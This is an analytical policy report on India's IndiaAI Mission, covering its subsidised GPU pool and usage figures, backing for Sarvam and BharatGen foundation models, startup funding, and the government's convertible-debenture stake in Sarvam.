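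Government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, the most of any group. Startups and small businesses had 76, researchers 31 and students five, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. But Takshashila found that more than 85% of the compute subsidy had gone to Indian generative AI models, and named seven projects. By value, the scheme mainly pays for a few large training runs, although the government presents it as wide access to computing power.

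Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) criticises the approval process for replacing a financial barrier with an administrative one. It proposes vouchers that users could spend with any cloud company that meets open technical standards, provided the users publish the models and datasets they produce. Vouchers would be quicker for a startup that misses the monthly deadline. However, the government would lose some of the bargaining power it gets from the tender unless it capped prices in another way. The publishing requirement might also put off companies that want to sell their models.

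The government could also ask for something in return for its money, such as a safety test, when the committee approves a proposal. IndiaAI does not list a safety or bias assessment among the parts of a proposal. It mentions regular audits, but as a security measure, along with restrictions on who can log in.

### What "onboarded" means

The Mission's target was 10,000 GPUs. Bidders offered 18,693 in the first round, and the official total rose to 34,333 in May 2025 and 38,231 in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The March 2026 figure seems to be the latest exact count. In October 2026, an undated notice on the government's Digital India website, *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, still gave the size of the pool as "more than 38 thousand".

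These GPUs are "onboarded", meaning that a company has agreed to rent them out through the portal at the panel price. They may have been in its data centre for years, or may not have arrived yet. When MeitY reported the first 18,693 GPUs to the Rajya Sabha, 14,461 were already running on the bidders' own premises. The companies had bought those before the Mission agreed a price with anyone. Some may have bought them in the hope of winning, but the Mission cannot take credit for all of that capacity.

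Later chips took longer to arrive. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Jio and CtrlS, two first-round winners, had installed none and pointed out that they had until 7 August.

The headline total also counts every chip equally, although their power varies widely. An L4, which suits small jobs such as translation, counts as much as a B200, which costs seven times more to rent. The first round had a fairly strong mix, with 12,896 H100s. But training a large model takes thousands of similar chips linked together, so idle L4s can't replace H100s. The pool's chips are also spread over many companies' data centres, which makes it harder to link enough of them.

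Even allowing for this, demand has been weak. Takshashila reported in February 2026 that the portal had just over 300 users and that 15,114 (38%) of its roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

The government still plans to expand the pool. In February 2026 it announced another 20,000 GPUs, while Takshashila put the number the government was seeking at 25,000, mostly B200s. According to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026), the minister assured industry leaders in Hyderabad in July that India would expand its computing capacity, but he gave no number. The bidding round that officials described in October covers 10,000 GPUs.

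The government has ordered one planned system itself. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported a purchase order for a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations a second, at a government data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. AIRAWAT, an earlier government AI computer with 320 Nvidia A100 chips, runs at 0.2 exaflops. If the government measured both in the same way, the new system will be more than five times as powerful. ANI did not give the new system's price or delivery date.

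### The puzzle of the 93.18 lakh hours

By August 2026 the Mission had 15 suppliers and had approved 237 projects, for which it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours. That is 2.8% of the about 333 million GPU-hours that a pool of 38,000 GPUs provides when running all year (38,000 × 8,760 hours).

The figure cannot be a full count of single-chip hours, so it does not show that 97% of the pool is idle. Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to the press reports that veda.ng cites. Over 180 days, that is 177 lakh GPU-hours, almost twice the supposed total for all 237 projects. The reported bill of Rs 246.71 crore supports this reading of the deal, since 177 lakh hours at the panel's six-month price of Rs 139 an hour come to Rs 246 crore.

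The subsidy figures lead to the same conclusion. In May 2026 the portal page *Number of Our Users* listed a total subsidy of Rs 1,325.87 crore. Dividing that by 93.18 lakh hours gives Rs 1,423 an hour, more than four times the full hourly price of a B200. If the 15,114 GPUs that Takshashila counted had run continuously, they would have used 93.18 lakh hours in 26 days.

MeitY may have left the foundation models out of the count, which would remove Sarvam's hours. But this explanation works only if those models received far more than 85% of the subsidy. Otherwise, up to Rs 199 crore would remain for the other projects, or Rs 213 per GPU-hour, which is more than the full hourly price of an H100.

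The figure may instead count hours of whole machines, most of which contain eight chips. A machine with eight H100s costs Rs 1,224 an hour on the portal and one with eight B200s costs Rs 2,584, so an average subsidy of Rs 1,423 would be plausible for teams whose full costs the Mission covers. The sanctioned total would then be about 75 million GPU-hours, or 22% of a year's capacity. This explanation fits the subsidy figures better than the first, but it is inferred from prices and MeitY would have to confirm it. Until then, Takshashila's 38% is a better guide to how busy the pool is.

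The portal's wording also suggests that the Rs 1,100 crore of compute subsidy Takshashila called "disbursed" had only been sanctioned. The figure is most likely an earlier reading of the portal's running total, labelled "Total Subsidy Allocated". The table below that total lists the date by which each applicant must start using the GPUs, so the allocation comes before any use.

Outlook Business made the same mistake in mid-2025, when it reported that the Mission had "disbursed" about Rs 111.85 crore under the scheme. Sarvam's Rs 98.68 crore probably accounts for most of that sum. The government had selected Sarvam only on 26 April, so the company could not yet have used six months of computing.

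### Buying five years in advance

Until 2026, the suppliers carried nearly all the risk of weak demand. They paid for the chips, accepted the low panel prices and earned nothing from the scheme while the chips were idle. The October report in Business Standard describes two changes that would help them.

Officials plan to encourage suppliers to rent out their GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, which would be higher than the panel price. The industry asked for this, and the government agreed so that the companies could stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. The plan costs the government nothing and would put idle chips to use. But if foreign demand is strong, suppliers will have a reason to favor customers abroad, and Indian users might find the cheap hours harder to get. The officials did not mention any rule that would reserve capacity for Indian users.

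The other change is much more expensive. For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and distribute it to applicants. If that covers every hour of every chip, the total is 438 million GPU-hours. The official who explained the plan cited two existing prices as examples, Rs 57 for an Intel Gaudi 2 and Rs 168 for an AMD MI300X. At those prices, the purchase would cost between Rs 2,497 crore and Rs 7,358 crore. The higher figure is well above the compute pillar's entire outlay of Rs 4,563 crore, and the lower one is about two and a half times the whole Mission's allotment for 2026–27.

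At the current B200 price of Rs 323, the bill would be over Rs 14,000 crore, more than the entire Mission's outlay. MeitY must therefore intend to buy fewer hours, choose cheaper chips or get much lower prices for such a long commitment. Users' payments could also cover part of the cost. Five years from late 2026 would run well past March 2029, when the Mission's term ends.

The purchase would at least solve the Mission's problem of unspent money, because the government would have to pay the suppliers whether or not anyone used the chips. But high spending on compute would then no longer show that Indian researchers and startups were using it.

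### Compute or data

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist and columnist Nishant Sahdev (2026) argues that the Mission has its priorities the wrong way round. He asks whether computing power and data would each become available without public money. He argues that computing power would, because large companies around the world are competing to make it cheaper, so a subsidy gives India only a few years' head start. Chips also lose their value within a few years.

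Sahdev argues that Indian data is becoming scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the internet, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usage first. Much of the country's knowledge exists only in speech, and some of it disappears as elderly speakers die. Privacy law is also making it more expensive to collect material about people. Sahdev would keep the compute subsidy, since a startup that cannot afford a GPU cannot begin. But he wants additional money to pay for recording languages that have few written texts, scanning public archives such as court records and radio tapes, and settling who owns the data that public platforms generate.

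He is right that AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. But this is the cost of matching an old result, and much of the fall comes from better software, so the price of renting a particular chip may fall much more slowly. A company that wants to compete with the latest models also has to do more than match old ones.

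Prices in the Indian pool have barely changed. According to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, machines with eight H100s, H200s or B200s cost the same in March 2026 as in May 2025. The panel's prices were already below commercial rates, so they may have had little room to fall.

Sahdev's point about ageing chips has a different weakness. The Mission has mostly subsidised the rental of GPUs that companies own, although he writes that it "has bought a great many stoves", meaning GPUs. If an H100 is worthless in 2032, its owner bears the loss. The five-year purchase announced two months after his article would change this, because it would commit the government to today's chips at a price agreed today. The government would lose out if newer chips did the same work for less.

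The best argument for the subsidy is that it gives Indian teams affordable GPUs sooner and keeps the chips in India. When the tender opened in 2024, renting a GPU in India cost an estimated twice as much as in countries with large numbers of them, according to Business Standard. Indian teams would have been at a disadvantage while they waited for prices to fall. Takshashila adds that the subsidy probably creates demand for Indian data centres. Chips inside the country would also remain available if a foreign cloud company withdrew, though India would still depend on imports for new ones, and MeitY notes that GPUs come mainly from a single country.

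Sahdev's case for data is strongest on spoken languages, because speakers cannot be recorded once they have died. The amounts involved are small by the Mission's standards, since the compute pillar has almost 23 times the outlay of AIKosh. The Mission has left so much unspent that more money for recordings would not have to come out of the compute subsidy. But recording and scanning would need trained staff and consent procedures before much of the extra money could be spent.

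More than half the pool was idle in February 2026, so better data for the existing GPUs would probably help Indian AI more than another 10,000 GPUs would. The pool can also help produce that data. IndiaAI's user guide recommends the pool's A100s for reading scanned documents at scale and for training speech recognition, the main computing jobs in turning old court files and radio tapes into training data.

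## Public support for Indian foundation models

By July 2026 the government had identified 20 foundation model proposals to support. It calls such models "sovereign" when Indian teams build and control them. The two best-known recipients are Sarvam, a private startup in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium of universities.

### The call for proposals

On 30 January 2025 MeitY invited startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose models trained on Indian data. These could be large language models, small ones for a particular field, or multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. According to IndiaAI, a panel of experts would review proposals monthly, first come, first served. The panel judged the team, its technical plan and timetable, the likely uses and the cost.

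Ethics was also a selection criterion. Applicants had to commit to fairness and to reducing bias, and to comply with India's data protection and information technology laws. The English text of the call, reproduced in the Malayalam newspaper Janmabhumi, asks applicants to describe these measures in their proposals. It doesn't require the finished model to pass a safety test, though each selected team signs its own funding agreement, which could add such a requirement.

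Under the call, the developer keeps the intellectual property and the government gets a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. Abhishek Singh, who then ran the Mission, told applicants that they could sell their models while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The licence is of limited use on its own, because the call doesn't oblige the developer to run the model for a ministry, and a ministry would need GPUs and engineers to run it itself.

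The call also does not require anyone to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which outsiders need to run or modify it. A startup could take the support and keep its model closed to everyone except the government. Sarvam and another startup, Soket, both proposed open-source models, though the call did not require it.

IndiaAI first gives a team a grant, credits for computing time or both, and pays out as the team reaches agreed milestones. It may later invest more money in exchange for shares. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes the call as making the terms subject to "mutual consent and agreement". Teams may raise money elsewhere at the same time. Singh also said that they could build on existing open-source models instead of training from scratch if they convinced the experts.

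### From 506 proposals to 20

IndiaAI received 67 proposals in the first round and another 120 in the second, according to Inc42's *Govt To ‘Pause’ Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22*. By the final deadline of 30 April 2025, it had received 506 in total, so 319 arrived in the third round. The first 67 were all the proposals received before the first deadline, not a shortlist, as IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* describes them.

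MeitY chose Sarvam first, on 26 April 2025, and then three more startups: Soket, Gnani.AI and Gan AI. It chose eight others in September. Agarwal (2025) reported in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* that these eight would share Rs 1,500 crore, with Rs 989 crore going to BharatGen. The other seven, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal Analytics, would average Rs 73 crore each.

The total of 20 comes from a parliamentary reply of 22 July 2026, which ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* reported. It covers 12 large language models and 8 small ones, about 4% of the proposals received. The minister said the government had "identified" these proposals for support, which is a weaker claim than saying it had sanctioned money for all of them. The Mission aims for at least 15 to 20 models, so it nominally has enough candidates.

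Some of the first four teams have delivered smaller models than they proposed. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. Sarvam proposed 120 billion and released 105 billion. Gan AI proposed a 70-billion-parameter model with very good speech. A company called Chariot seems to have taken its place, since IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) counts Chariot among the first four teams, although it was founded only in 2026. Chariot's language model, which MeitY's secretary launched on 26 November 2026, has about 11 billion parameters. Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026) adds that it also comes in versions with 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, small enough for laptops and phones.

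Smaller models may be just as good value, because they cost less to run and training methods have improved since early 2025. But the original sizes were part of what the experts approved, and MeitY has not explained the changes.

Gnani.AI proposed a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and the minister's July reply lists a speech-to-speech model from the company. Avataar AI is working on video generation. Soket proposed a 120-billion-parameter model for defence, healthcare and education. A government statement in Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists Soket among the four teams that launched models at the February 2026 summit, but IMPRI names only the other three.

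### Sarvam

Sarvam received computing time but no cash. In November 2026, its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the Mission had given about 20 startups access to GPUs at a 40% discount and paid the subsidy to the cloud companies (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). His account fits the reported subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore better than the reports that the Mission covered the whole bill do.

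Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*. By then the company had trained two models from scratch, which Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which means each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. The 30-billion-parameter model uses 2.4 billion parameters at a time and the 105-billion-parameter model about 10.3 billion, so they need much less computation to run than their full size suggests.

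Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens (word fragments) and the larger one on 12 trillion. The text included code, mathematics and web pages, and a large share of it was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The company then trained the models on worked examples and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Sarvam's publicly supported computing went into the final training runs. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, or roughly 10²⁴ calculations for the two models together. If Sarvam's H100 chips ran at 40% of their top speed, this would take about 7 lakh GPU-hours, and at 20% about 14 lakh. At either speed, the final runs account for less than a tenth of Sarvam's allocation of about 177 lakh GPU-hours. This small share is not evidence of waste, because experiments,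 reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training text can easily use more computing than the final run. Sarvam and MeitY have not published how many of the allocated hours the company used.

Anyone can download both models from AIKosh or Hugging Face. Sarvam AI's model card lists the larger one under the Apache licence, which allows commercial use and modification, so a ministry could use the larger model even without the Mission's special licence.

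Sarvam compared the 105-billion-parameter model with three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the scores, in per cent, on six of the tests.

| Test | What it covers | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across academic subjects | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
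| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 | Multi-step tasks using tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam's model came second on four of these tests, first on Tau2 and third on SWE-Bench. That is a good result for a startup's first model of this size, but the rival models were already five to seven months old, and their makers have since replaced them.

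Sarvam wrote its own test for Indian languages by translating 110 English prompts into the 22 languages that the Indian constitution lists, each in its own script and in the Latin letters many people use for messaging. Gemini 3, a Google model, then compared Sarvam's answers with those of rival models. Sarvam's larger model won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% in science, mathematics and coding. Translated prompts are a poor substitute for questions that speakers of these languages might ask, and fluent speakers would be better judges than Gemini.

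Sarvam's post gives two AIME 2025 scores for its 30-billion-parameter model, 88.3% in the text and 80.0% in the table. The higher score is the larger model's, so its use in the text is probably a copying error.

Sarvam built a safety training set that covers risks specific to India and used automated attacks to find prompts that made the model misbehave. This is a fairly serious effort for a company of its size. But Sarvam's benchmark tables have no safety score, so a public body considering the model can't tell how well the effort worked.

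On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711. According to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, its average on eight tests of conversational agents was 73.9, up from 42.6 for the February version, and its score for Indian languages was 79.1, up from 30.1. These gains came after the subsidised access had ended. The February version had won 90% of its language comparisons in one of Sarvam's tests but scored only 30.1 in another, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

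According to the model card, the new results come from internal testing and no third party has audited the model in a bank, call centre or government office.

Sarvam uses the models in its own products. The smaller one runs Samvaad, a service for building conversational agents, and the larger one runs Indus, an AI assistant. In November Sarvam launched Prism, which is based on the 105-billion-parameter model and makes decisions for businesses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. When MeitY selected the company, the planned uses were public and were named "2047: Citizen Connect" and "AI4Pragati", but Sarvam's release post mentions neither.

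### BharatGen

BharatGen began in September 2024 at IIT Bombay, a leading Indian engineering institute, with money from the Department of Science and Technology. The department first gave it Rs 235 crore, according to IANS's *India bets big on public digital infrastructure model for AI with BharatGen*. Eight other institutions have joined it, and it now operates as a company.

The Mission's share of BharatGen's funding is less certain. Kanchwala, in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, puts it at Rs 988.6 crore and warns that the total is not settled. IIT Bombay's *The BharatGen Initiative* puts MeitY's commitment at Rs 1,058 crore, which would bring public support to Rs 1,293 crore. Even the lower figure is ten times Sarvam's subsidy and half the outlay of the Foundation Models pillar, although some of it may come from the compute pillar.

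BharatGen cannot have received most of this money by the end of 2025, because the whole Mission had spent Rs 276.10 crore by then. The consortium told Agarwal that most of the money would go on computing and less than a quarter on staff, data and overheads. Its support, like Sarvam's, is therefore mainly GPU time that the Mission pays for as the team uses it.

BharatGen's first language model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi. At the February summit it launched Param2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages. In *'Most real-world use cases don’t need trillion-parameter AI'* (Padmanabhan, 2026), BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said that training had used roughly 4,000 GPUs for over a month. That is around 29 lakh GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s at the panel's original monthly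 rate of Rs 149 an hour, training would have cost about Rs 43 crore, or less than 5% of the Mission's allocation. That would leave most of the money for the larger models that Bal promised for later in 2026.

The model BharatGen released in February was a "pre-trained checkpoint". It had learned to continue a text but had little or no training in following instructions, so developers must fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task) before most people can use it. This suits the consortium's plan to supply a base for others to build on. BharatGen has also released Shrutam2, which turns speech into text, Sooktam2, which turns text into speech, and Patram, which reads images of Indian documents.

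BharatGen treats its models as public goods. IANS reports that government departments, banks, hospitals and courts can install them on their own machines, even without an internet connection. For a court that handles sealed records, that would be an advantage over a chatbot that runs on somebody else's servers.

It is much harder to tell how good the models are. Neither Padmanabhan nor Kanchwala gives a test score for Param2. In a statement in Construction World, the government says the Indian models beat leading frontier models on some regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents, but it doesn't name the tests or say which Indian model won. Anyone who downloads an open model can at least test it, and a base model needs fine-tuning before many tests make sense, but neither point explains why a project with this much public money would not publish a table like Sarvam's.

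Use of the models is at an early stage. At the summit, BharatGen demonstrated MahaGPT, a tool for government work that it developed with a Maharashtra state agency, according to Voice&Data. In November 2026, BharatGen formed an advisory board that includes the head of the National Stock Exchange and two retired military deputy chiefs. The board cannot approve or block decisions. BharatGen said it was moving from building models to deploying them.

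### Build or adapt

Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, argued for sovereign models at a Bengaluru conference on 17 November 2026 by comparing the AI trade to colonial trade. He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, just as it once exported cotton and imported cloth. When Indians use ChatGPT, their questions leave the country and help improve a foreign product, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

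That same week Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that rents out eight AI models running on GPUs in India. Six of the eight are Chinese, including models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described the angry reaction from critics, who asked why a company the government had chosen to build Indian models was selling foreign ones. Kumar replied that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country, and that Sarvam had bought the GPUs for this service privately. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied any misuse of the Mission's support and treated Sarvam's commercial services as a separate matter.

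Sarvam probably broke no rule, but Token Factory weakens Raghavan's argument. If DeepSeek's model runs on a server in India, the user's questions don't go to China. Keeping data in India requires Indian servers and a model with public weights, but the model can come from any country. BharatGen's offer to run without an internet connection is useful for the same reason, but a hospital could get the same benefit from Google's open-weight Gemma.

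Adapting a foreign model is also far cheaper. Sarvam trained its larger model on 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning an existing model of the same design on 100 billion tokens of Indian text would take less than 1% as much computing. The team would have to collect the Indian text in either case.

Indian languages are a better reason to train a model from scratch. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Systems designed mainly for English split Indian words into many tokens, so the same sentence costs more and takes longer to process. To avoid this, Chariot's team mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. IANS reports that Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's system, and that the model performs 5% to 8% better in Indian languages with the same amount of computing. Developers cannot easily make this change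 to a finished model because it was trained on the old tokens.

It is less clear how long the advantage will last. Raghavan himself acknowledged that foreign models have improved in Indian languages. Sarvam also used Gemini 3 to judge answers in all 22 of them, which suggests that Gemini can handle them fairly well. The gap is likely to be widest in languages with little written text, such as Santali, and in speech.

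The remaining argument is that foreign supply could stop. A foreign company can cut off a service that runs on its own servers, perhaps on its government's orders. It can't take back weights that Indian users have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones, and the old ones would be out of date within a year or two. A country with teams that know how to train models could then carry on, if more slowly. This is a good reason to keep a few such teams at work, but it doesn't require every ministry to use their models. The protection is also only partial, because the teams themselves rely on a foreign supplier. CIO&Leader's *BharatGen Unveils 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* notes that BharatGen built Param2 in collaboration with Nvidia, and Sarvam trained on Nvidia's chips.

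Military buyers have the strongest need for Indian models. A model's weights don't reveal what data it learned from or whether someone trained it to behave differently in certain situations, so a navy may not want to risk using a Chinese model. iDEX, India's defence innovation scheme, has issued a call titled *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model* for a "fully sovereign" system for the Indian Navy that can process text, images, audio and sensor readings.

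By the standards of late 2026, Sarvam competes well among small, cheap models. In an independent user's comparison reported by Kanchwala, Sarvam-105B-1711 averaged 73.9 on the eight agent tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, was only a tenth of a point ahead, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 66.3. Sarvam charges about $0.15 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and Google charges $0.85. The objection that foreign models are stronger no longer holds in this part of the market, at least on these tests. The free alternatives are closer competitors. Token Factory itself offers Gemma 4 31B and a fast version of DeepSeek's latest model, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

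The objection is correct for the most capable models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, Sarvam's February model scored 11.2%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. Raghavan conceded that small models cannot do the work he has in mind in coding, cybersecurity and biology. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam announced a model of more than a trillion parameters in July. In mid-November, Sarvam was still planning the launch. Until then, it offers a Chinese model for rent to Indian customers who need a stronger model than its own.

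Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than the company. They argue that India has picked a few champions without building the industry around them, and that it should judge its progress by the depth of that industry rather than the number of firms selected or GPUs allocated. They consider Token Factory a sensible response to weak demand for Indian models. That seems fair, and it suggests that the Mission has neglected demand. The Mission pays teams to train models, but the call doesn't promise that any ministry will buy them.

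Sarvam's subsidy still looks like good value. For Rs 98.68 crore, or about $11 million, the Mission helped to create an open model that anyone can use and a team that has since improved it without subsidised GPUs. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that private investors put that sum into the company in June 2026. The case for BharatGen's much larger allocation is weaker for now, because without test scores a ministry cannot know whether Param2 would serve it better than a free foreign model of the same size. There is still good reason to fund a public consortium, which can serve languages and institutions that would never repay a private investor.

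## Startup finance and the state's stake in Sarvam

The Cabinet set aside Rs 1,942.50 crore for AI startups, but no equity or loan scheme under this pillar seems to have opened by early December 2026. Startups have instead received small grants, help with expanding abroad and cheap computing time. The computing time may also make the government a shareholder in Sarvam.

### A startup pillar without a fund

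In December 2024 MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that it was planning a scheme to fund startups at the pre-seed, seed and growth stages. Pre-seed money usually pays for building a first product, seed money for testing whether customers want it, and growth money for expanding a business that already sells. MeitY did not say how much each stage would get, or whether startups would receive grants, loans or investment in exchange for shares. When asked what might keep startups from getting the money, MeitY said only that it had held several rounds of consultations.

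The Mission aims to support 1,050 startups, with funding that works out at Rs 1.85 crore each, or about $195,000 at the June 2026 exchange rate of roughly Rs 95 to the dollar. That could fund a small team while it builds a product, but it would do little for a growth-stage company.

The government has not published the Mission's spending by pillar, so outsiders cannot tell how much startups have received. By the end of 2025 it was at most 14% of the startup pillar's outlay, since the whole Mission had spent only Rs 276.10 crore. The delay may be partly because a fund is harder to set up than a grant competition, since officials have to value young companies and later defend the investments that fail.

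### Ten startups in Europe and ten in cancer hospitals

IndiaAI Startups Global is the programme that sent startups abroad. According to PIB's December 2025 fact sheet, it is a partnership with the Paris startup campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris to help ten Indian companies enter the European market. Those ten are about 1% of the pillar's target, and the help is mainly training and contacts.

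Startups can also win money through the Mission's innovation challenges. The latest, CATCH 2.0, is a call for AI tools in cancer care that the Mission opened on 2 December 2026 with the National Cancer Grid, a network of hospitals. According to webindia123's *IndiaAI Mission invites proposals for AI-based cancer care solutions*, up to ten teams will get as much as Rs 50 lakh each for a pilot, in two instalments tied to agreed milestones. Up to seven of them may then get as much as Rs 1 crore each to roll out their tools more widely.

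The call would cost Rs 12 crore if every team received the maximum, or 0.6% of the startup pillar's outlay. The cancer network will pay part of the pilot grants. The call is also open to larger companies and research institutions, and the money may come instead from the applications pillar, which normally runs such challenges.

The first edition, in August 2025, drew 299 applications and had ten winners. The winning tools are still going through clinical validation and pilot use, so it is too early to know whether they help patients. But the design is good, because applicants must already have validated their technology in a relevant setting, and the winners test it in the network's hospitals with advice from specialists in oncology and regulation. The call for foundation models involved far more money but required no such test.

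### How GPU time turns into shares

In June 2026 Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government expected to hold 1–2% of Sarvam without paying cash for the shares. Sarvam had issued compulsorily convertible debentures to the government in return for subsidised GPU time, and the debentures were due to convert into shares during the company's $300 million funding round.

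A debenture is a form of loan. A compulsorily convertible debenture must convert into shares, whereas an ordinary convertible lets the lender choose repayment instead, so Sarvam would not have to repay the government in cash. Conversion usually happens when the company next agrees a share price with new investors. If a company has issued a debenture of Rs 1 crore and then sells new shares at Rs 1 lakh each, the debenture converts into 100 shares. If the contract also gives the holder a 20% discount for investing early, the conversion price is Rs 80,000 and the holder gets 125 shares.

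This suited a deal made in 2025, when Sarvam had almost no revenue and any valuation would have been a guess. The government could supply the computing first and let professional investors set the price later.

The IT company HCLTech paid Rs 1,427.25 crore for 41,421 Sarvam shares, according to HCL Technologies' *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026), a stock exchange filing. The price was about Rs 3.45 lakh a share. The investment equals nearly three-quarters of what the Cabinet set aside for all startups over five years under the IndiaAI Mission.

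At the round's valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, or Rs 143 crore to Rs 287 crore based on the valuation of Rs 14,342 crore after the round closed. The official subsidy to Sarvam was Rs 98.68 crore, so the government's stake would be worth 1.5 to 2.9 times the subsidy on paper.

The return depends on how much of Sarvam's Rs 246.71 crore computing bill the government paid. Reports conflict over whether the Mission covered 40% or all of it. In a February 2026 background note, PIB gave a third figure, putting support for startups building sovereign models at up to 25% of computing costs, "through a mix of grants and equity". The table shows the stake each amount would buy at the round's share price, without any discount.

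| Amount that converts | Rs crore | Stake in Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the bill | 61.68 | 0.4% |
| 40%, the official subsidy | 98.68 | 0.7% |
| The remaining 60% | 148.03 | 1.0% |
| The whole bill | 246.71 | 1.7% |

Only the last two rows reach the reported 1–2%. This is some evidence that the Mission paid the whole bill and took debentures either for all of it or for the part it did not count as a subsidy. In that case the stake would be worth between 0.6 and 1.2 times the public money, so the government might not have broken even. But the official subsidy could also have bought 1% if the contract gave the government a discount of 31% or more. The conversion terms would show which explanation is right, but Free Press Journal does not give them.

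All these values are on paper. Sarvam's revenue was Rs 45.10 crore in the year to March 2026, by its unaudited accounts, so investors valued the company at over 300 times its annual sales. Revenue had grown thirtyfold from Rs 1.50 crore the year before. Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* puts the net loss for that earlier year at about Rs 102 crore. If the government holds 1% and paid only the official subsidy, a 31% fall in the valuation would wipe out its gain. The government also could not easily sell its stake, because Sarvam isn't listed on a stock exchange.

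### The round closed, but the conversion is unconfirmed

Sarvam raised $234 million in June and another $74 million in August, which completed the round, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026). Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* reports that Nvidia paid about Rs 238 crore for 1.66% of the company. That price helps estimate what a private buyer would have paid for a stake the size of the government's.

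Neither report names the government among the investors, but this proves little because a report on fundraising could easily leave out a conversion, which brings in no new money.

The published shareholdings are a better clue to whether the government's debentures have converted into shares. HCLTech's 41,421 shares were 10.46% of Sarvam in June, so Sarvam had about 396,000 shares in total. In August Sarvam issued 20,251 more. That alone would cut HCLTech's holding to 9.95%, exactly the figure Kanchwala gives. Adding a government stake of 1–2%, which is at least 4,000 shares, would have cut it further, so Sarvam almost certainly did not add the government's shares to the total between June and August. Either the June total already included them, as share counts often do for debentures that must convert, or both totals left them out and the conversion had still not happened.

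### Funder, shareholder, customer and rule-maker

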